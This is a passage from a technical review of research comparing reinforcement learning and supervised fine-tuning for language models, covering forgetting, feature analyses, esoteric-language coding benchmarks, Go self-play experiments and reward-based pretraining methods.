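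The three-strategy example shows what "close" means. Suppose A and B both solve the new task. RL ends with probabilities of 0.625, 0.375 and 0 for the three strategies, while SFT on a teacher that uses only B ends with 0, 1 and 0. Both tuned models always succeed, but the KL divergence of the tuned model from the starting one is ln(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22 after RL and ln(1/0.3) ≈ 1.20 after SFT, so SFT moves the model over five times as far.

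Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea more directly with a small image classifier. They first trained it on pictures of clothing and handwritten digits, then only on the digits. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd digit. One SFT version taught the model to label every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, whereas RL rewarded any correct label. KL divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in how much the model forgot about clothing. In the language models, it explained 71%.

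The best evidence that distance matters more than the algorithm came from an SFT run. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would move the classifier least, then trained it on those labels. This classifier forgot even less than the one trained with RL. They also compared four training methods on the science questions and found that learning from the model's own answers reduced forgetting, whether or not the method penalised wrong answers.

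They prove that, under idealised conditions, RL with a 0/1 reward converges to the solution with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. They acknowledge that neural networks don't generally meet those conditions. The theorem also uses KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting, although both directions predicted it well in the classifier.

A model can stay close to its original behaviour on the new task and still lose other skills. In the three-strategy example, RL reaches the closest possible solution that always succeeds, but strategy C still disappears. This is how RL can forget less than SFT on average and still lower Qwen's ToolUse score by 8 points. The divergence indicates how much forgetting to expect, but not which tasks it will affect, and it can't explain why Gemma gained 9 points on the same test.

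Other work suggests that the divergence does not always predict even how much a model forgets. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that an RL model kept more of an earlier skill than an SFT model, although its output probabilities had moved further from those of the starting model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) finds that forgetting also depends on how varied the starting model's outputs are. In a simplified setting with bell-shaped probability curves, SFT could forget less than RL when the starting distribution had a single peak, while RL was more robust when it had several. Language models are probably closer to the case with several peaks, since they can usually answer in many ways.

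### Features behind the gains

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked for the same contrast inside models. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B by SFT and by RL on the same mathematics data. The table shows results on two tests outside mathematics:

| Starting model | Test | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | CommonsenseQA | 20.1% | 19.6% | 50.5% |
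| Qwen2.5-7B | CommonsenseQA | 77.6% | 30.1% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | SciQ (science) | 78.5% | 51.8% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SciQ (science) | 86.9% | 79.4% | 90.7% |

They then used sparse crosscoders, small networks that represent the activity of several models with one shared list of features. A feature is a recurring pattern of activity, and the crosscoder shows how strongly each model uses it. Most features were present both before and after training. SFT introduced many features nearly unique to the tuned model, most of them early in training, and dropped some of the original ones. RL introduced far fewer and mostly changed the strength of existing features. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern.

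To find features that might cause the gains, Shi and colleagues took questions that the starting model got wrong and the RL model got right. They kept the features that, on all five benchmarks outside mathematics, were more active in the RL model just before it answered. This left 50 features for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B. Switching them off made the RL models fail 14% to 46% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Strengthening them in the starting models corrected 13% to 56% of earlier mistakes.

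Shi and colleagues conclude that the starting models already had the knowledge but did not activate it. That fits the idea that RL makes existing strategies more common, and the interventions are stronger evidence than a comparison of activity alone. But choosing questions the model had got wrong makes the effects look larger. A model that has got a four-option question wrong will be right a third of the time if it switches to another option at random. Several of the gains are close to this, including 33% and 40% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The 56% gain on SciQ is harder to explain this way. Strengthening the same number of randomly chosen features would be a useful comparison.

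It is also unclear what the features do. Qwen3-4B-Base began at 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, so it was doing no better than guessing. Features that are active just before the answer could help the model retrieve what it knows, or only help it choose an option in the expected way. The effects also appeared on LogiQA and PIQA, which were not used to select the features, so the effects are not specific to the original five benchmarks. But both tests are also multiple-choice, and a benchmark with free-form answers would better separate the two explanations.

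## Learning to reason by reward from the start

If RL mainly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has, then pretraining limits what RL can achieve. Developers can respond by improving the pretraining data or adding a preparatory stage. In *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) instead propose replacing the pretraining objective. They argue that next-token prediction gives a model habits that later RL can't undo, so a model should learn to reason by reward from the start.

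### The argument

The first premise is that most text leaves out the reasoning behind it. Han and colleagues call such text passive data. "5 × 7 = 35" gives only the result, while "5 × 7 = (7 + 7) + (7 + 7) + 7 = 35" also shows a way to reach it.

They also argue that predicting passive data encourages shortcuts. A model trained on sums can lower its loss by learning where the equals sign goes, without learning to add. Similarly, a model asked to write Python with list positions counted from 1 often goes back to counting from 0, as Python normally does.

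The third premise is that these habits carry over into RL. RL explores answers close to those the model already gives, especially with a KL penalty, so the model can get stuck in a local minimum, where no small change improves its solution even though a better one exists further away.

Finally, Han and colleagues cite a precedent from the board game Go. AlphaGo first imitated human games and then improved through RL. Its successor AlphaZero began with random play, learned only by playing against itself, and surpassed AlphaGo. From this, they infer that imitation may hold language models back in the same way.

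The first two premises are plausible, but they may be a reason to change the training text rather than the training objective. Gandhi and colleagues, for example, kept ordinary next-token prediction and prepared Llama for RL on Countdown by training it on mathematical text rewritten to include checking and backtracking. The third premise is too strong if it means that RL can never overcome the model's initial preferences, because RL made some chess moves the model's first choice even though they were very unlikely at the start.

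### Simple tasks in unfamiliar languages

Han and colleagues tested whether reasoning transfers by giving six models simple tasks in two obscure programming languages, Brainfuck and Befunge. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their values. Befunge programs are laid out on a grid and can run in any direction. The prompts explained each language's rules and included example programs.

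The models averaged about 12% in Brainfuck and 29% in Befunge. The Befunge figure seems to average all three tasks but use only the ten-example scores for printing. Averaging all the published Befunge scores gives 43%. OpenAI's o1, which was trained with extensive RL, did far better than the other models in Brainfuck. With ten examples, it printed two-letter words correctly 65% of the time, while no other model exceeded 13%. It also copied five-character strings with 95% accuracy, but sorted five elements correctly only 1% of the time.

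In Befunge, o1 had no such lead. With ten examples, it scored 93% on printing, while GPT-4o scored 100%. No model scored above 2% on generating Fibonacci numbers, and all six scored zero on factorials.

These results show poor transfer but not its cause. All six models were pretrained by next-token prediction, so there was no model trained by reward from the start to compare them with. The best Brainfuck results came from a model that had RL after ordinary pretraining, the sequence Han and colleagues consider a trap.

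### What changed by 2026

Newer models still do badly at writing such programs without an agent's tools. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 problems in each of five obscure languages. The best models solved every problem in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any of the obscure languages. The problems range from adding two numbers to classical algorithms, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

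Coding agents, which can edit files and run programs, do much better. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave six agents the same problems in four of the languages. The agents could test programs as often as they liked and submit up to three answers per problem. Together, the two studies show how much GPT-5.4's Brainfuck score depended on the conditions:

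| Conditions | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One reply, no example programs | 2.5% |
| Up to five rounds with feedback from running the code | 6.2% |
| Agent, writing Brainfuck directly | 36% |
| Agent, free to choose its method | 98.8% |

GPT-5.4 also solved every problem in the other three languages. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80% of the problems in each of Brainfuck and Befunge-98. Both agents often wrote a Python program that generated the code they needed. On one problem, Opus first wrote a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program directly, but it failed. Opus then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-byte output passed every test. When the researchers banned generators, Opus solved only 34% of the Brainfuck problems.

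The improvement therefore came largely from tools and from being able to keep working in a familiar language. This partly supports Han and colleagues, because the agents' skill still depended heavily on that language. But writing a working generator also requires understanding the unfamiliar language's rules, and a human programmer might well take the same approach. Neither study covers models released after June 2026.

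Knowing the strategy was not enough for weaker agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 of the 80 Brainfuck problems with or without written advice to use a generator. With both the advice and a library of helper code, it solved 64. Its main difficulty was carrying out the strategy. Cheng and colleagues treat this separately from choosing a strategy in their theory.

### The Go experiment

AlphaZero differed from AlphaGo in more than its starting point. Han and colleagues note that its network architecture also changed, for example, so they ran a more controlled comparison on a small 9×9 board. One agent learned only from rewards. Others first imitated games by the top 100 players, and two of these then went through RL with a KL penalty. The reward-only agent beat all of them:

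| Opponent | Reward-only agent's win rate |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 100% |
| Imitation, then RL with a KL coefficient of 0.1 | 66% |
| Imitation, then RL with a KL coefficient of 0.5 | 92% |

The stronger the penalty, the worse the imitation-trained agent did. But Han and colleagues don't report any matches against an agent trained by imitation and then by RL without a penalty. They accept that, without the penalty and with unlimited training, both approaches could reach the same best strategy. Their result is good evidence against forcing an agent to stay close to human play, but much weaker evidence against starting from it.

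They defend the penalty as a realistic condition, because a language model trained without one can learn to write gibberish that still earns rewards. This danger is greatest when a learned model gives the reward. When correctness can be checked automatically, developers can often leave the penalty out, as *AgentMath* did. But Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL tends to keep a model close to its starting point even without a penalty, so removing the penalty may not remove all of the starting model's influence.

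Han and colleagues also ran a small test with a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The task was to choose which of four vectors was orthogonal (at right angles) to a given one:

| Training | Training questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 89% |
| RL only | 94% | 93% |
| SFT, then RL | 100% | 80% |

The SFT examples contained answers without reasoning, so the model learned to answer directly and wrote no steps for RL to improve. This supports the concern about passive data. However, the RL-only model had also been trained with next-token prediction and instruction tuning before the experiment, and RL still helped it. The gain was small, with the RL-only model answering four more of the 100 test questions correctly than the original model.

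### Why language is harder than Go

Go suits reward-only training unusually well. A player on a 9×9 board has at most 82 choices per turn, including passing, and the rules determine who wins. In self-play, the opponent is equally strong. Even two players that move at random each win about half their games, so there are wins and losses to learn from immediately.

A randomly initialised language model has no such advantage. Han and colleagues put the vocabulary of natural language at about 40,000 tokens. If the model chose among them at random, it would produce a particular ten-token solution about once in 10⁴⁶ attempts. It would guess a one-token answer about once in 40,000 attempts, or once in 2,500 groups of 16, but RL would then reward a guess made without reasoning.

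Han and colleagues accept that RL from scratch is infeasible in ordinary language, so they propose starting with artificial tasks that use few symbols, then gradually increasing the difficulty and the vocabulary. To move to language, a developer would keep the network's middle layers and adapt the input and output layers. The developer would also store knowledge in a separate memory and give the reasoning network only a short context, so that it has fewer chance correlations to exploit.

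The evidence that such reasoning would transfer is indirect. The paper cites the common practice of pretraining on code before natural language, and research showing that a transformer with random internal weights can do modular arithmetic when only its embedding layers are trained. Neither example involves learning to reason by reward. The paper also acknowledges that badly chosen artificial tasks could trap a model just as text might.

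### Rewarding correct predictions

A less radical approach keeps the pretrained model and trains it with RL on ordinary text. In Reinforcement Pre-Training (Dong, Dong et al., 2025), a model reasons about how a passage continues before predicting the next token. For example, it might see "Electric force grows with charge" and have to predict "size".

Many tokens are easy to predict without reasoning, so a smaller model first selects positions where the next token is uncertain. At each of these positions, the model being trained writes eight responses, each with some reasoning and a prediction of the text that follows. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the real continuation and ends where a token ends, and 0 otherwise. GRPO then makes the responses with higher rewards more likely.

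The starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, so this was not a test of learning to reason from scratch. The text came from 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions. On the hardest tokens, prediction accuracy rose from 20.4% with ordinary prediction to 23.8% after the new training.

Dong and colleagues then ran ordinary RL on 256 questions from another dataset and tested the models on 200 others from the same source:

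| Preparation | Before ordinary RL | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2% | 52.7% |
| More next-token prediction | 10.7% | 13.0% |
| Reinforcement Pre-Training | 56.3% | 58.3% |

Ordinary RL added only 1.5 to 2.3 points in each case, so nearly all of the new method's advantage existed before ordinary RL began. The collapse after more next-token prediction resembles the damage that imitation did to Qwen3 models that already reasoned well. It doesn't show that next-token prediction would harm a model that didn't already reason well.

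Reinforcement Pre-Training also raised scores on two broad tests, from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro and from 36.1% to 39.0% on SuperGPQA. But Dong and colleagues ran these tests before the ordinary RL stage, so the results don't show whether the method improves transfer after that stage.

### Rewarding useful thoughts

A 0/1 reward gives no credit to a thought that makes the right token more likely but not likely enough to be chosen. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use a graded reward instead:

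r = log p(x | context, thought) − log p̄(x | context)

Here x is the real next token, p is the probability the current model assigns to x after writing a thought, and p̄ is the probability a slowly updated copy of the model assigns to x without writing a thought. If a thought raises the token's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.92. If it lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.1, the reward is about −0.69.

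The model samples several thoughts, usually 16, for the same position, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The update applies only to the tokens in the thoughts. In these experiments, the method used one randomly chosen position per document and needed no answer checker.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-1.7B-Base using 1 billion tokens of general pretraining text. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same text with next-token prediction. All versions then went through the same SFT on reasoning examples and RL on MATH. The table shows average scores before and after those two later stages:

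| Preparation | Mathematics | Science and general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% → 34.3% | 34.5% → 42.4% |
| Next-token prediction | 30.8% → 34.6% | 32.0% → 42.7% |
| RLP | 31.7% → 36.0% | 39.7% → 45.7% |

This comparison comes closest to testing whether learning to think earlier in training improves transfer after later RL. The RL used mathematics, and the RLP model finished three points ahead of the next-token model on science and general knowledge. But it had led by 7.7 points there before SFT and RL, so the gap narrowed over those two stages. There are also no scores from between SFT and RL, so we can't tell how much of the final result came from transfer during RL.

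RLP also uses more computation per document because the model has to write thoughts. In a separate comparison with equal computation, RLP on 170 million tokens averaged 43.4%, while next-token prediction on 6 billion tokens averaged 38.0%. The models were compared before SFT or RL, so the test can't show whether the advantage would have lasted through those stages.

The results from a larger model are mixed. After the same later training stages, a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model with RLP scored 64.5% on science and general knowledge, compared with 58.9% without it, when each model always chose its most probable next token. When the researchers sampled answers and averaged over four runs, the RLP model scored lower, at 64.8% compared with 66.9%.

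### Starting reinforcement learning earlier

Both methods began with models that had already been extensively pretrained. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested how early ordinary RL can begin. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematical, and ran GRPO on mathematics problems starting from intermediate checkpoints.

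RL raised GSM8K pass@1 from about 2% to 18% on a checkpoint pretrained on only 4 billion tokens. The original checkpoint had eight worked examples in its prompt and the tuned model had none, so the gain is unlikely to come just from learning the answer format. However, the 18% comes from a successful run, and some runs from checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens failed to improve.

From 10 billion tokens onwards, direct RL matched SFT followed by RL on pass@1 when SFT used one solution per problem, but did worse when SFT used about 23. Direct RL was also less effective on the harder MATH problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mainly mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining increased direct RL's gains on these problems much more than enlarging the model to 4 billion parameters did.

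Direct RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K, whereas RL after SFT slightly lowered pass@32 in the example Bansal and colleagues show. They conclude that the earlier SFT causes the narrowing that other researchers attribute to RL. Earlier SFT can't explain every case, because Yue and colleagues found lower coverage after running RL directly on Qwen2.5-7B. They drew many more samples than Bansal and colleagues, and a model can gain at 32 attempts while losing at several hundred.

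On six benchmarks outside mathematics, RL left scores essentially unchanged, while SFT lowered the average by 4 to 8 points. Early RL therefore preserved this model's other skills, with no sign that mathematical reasoning had transferred to them. Bansal and colleagues didn't test whether early RL improves transfer after further pretraining and a second round of RL.

Another recipe combined RL and SFT by applying the average of their updates at each step. It had the best pass@32 of any recipe with one solution per problem and preserved the other skills, but its pass@1 was lower than that of direct RL or SFT.

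Bansal and colleagues found that, over the range they tested, checkpoints with higher pass@k before RL generally had higher pass@k afterwards. If next-token prediction trapped models in bad habits, longer pretraining should eventually have made RL less effective. RL also improved weakly pretrained chess checkpoints only a little. A language model trained by reward from the start might still generalise better, but Han and colleagues did not train one to compare.
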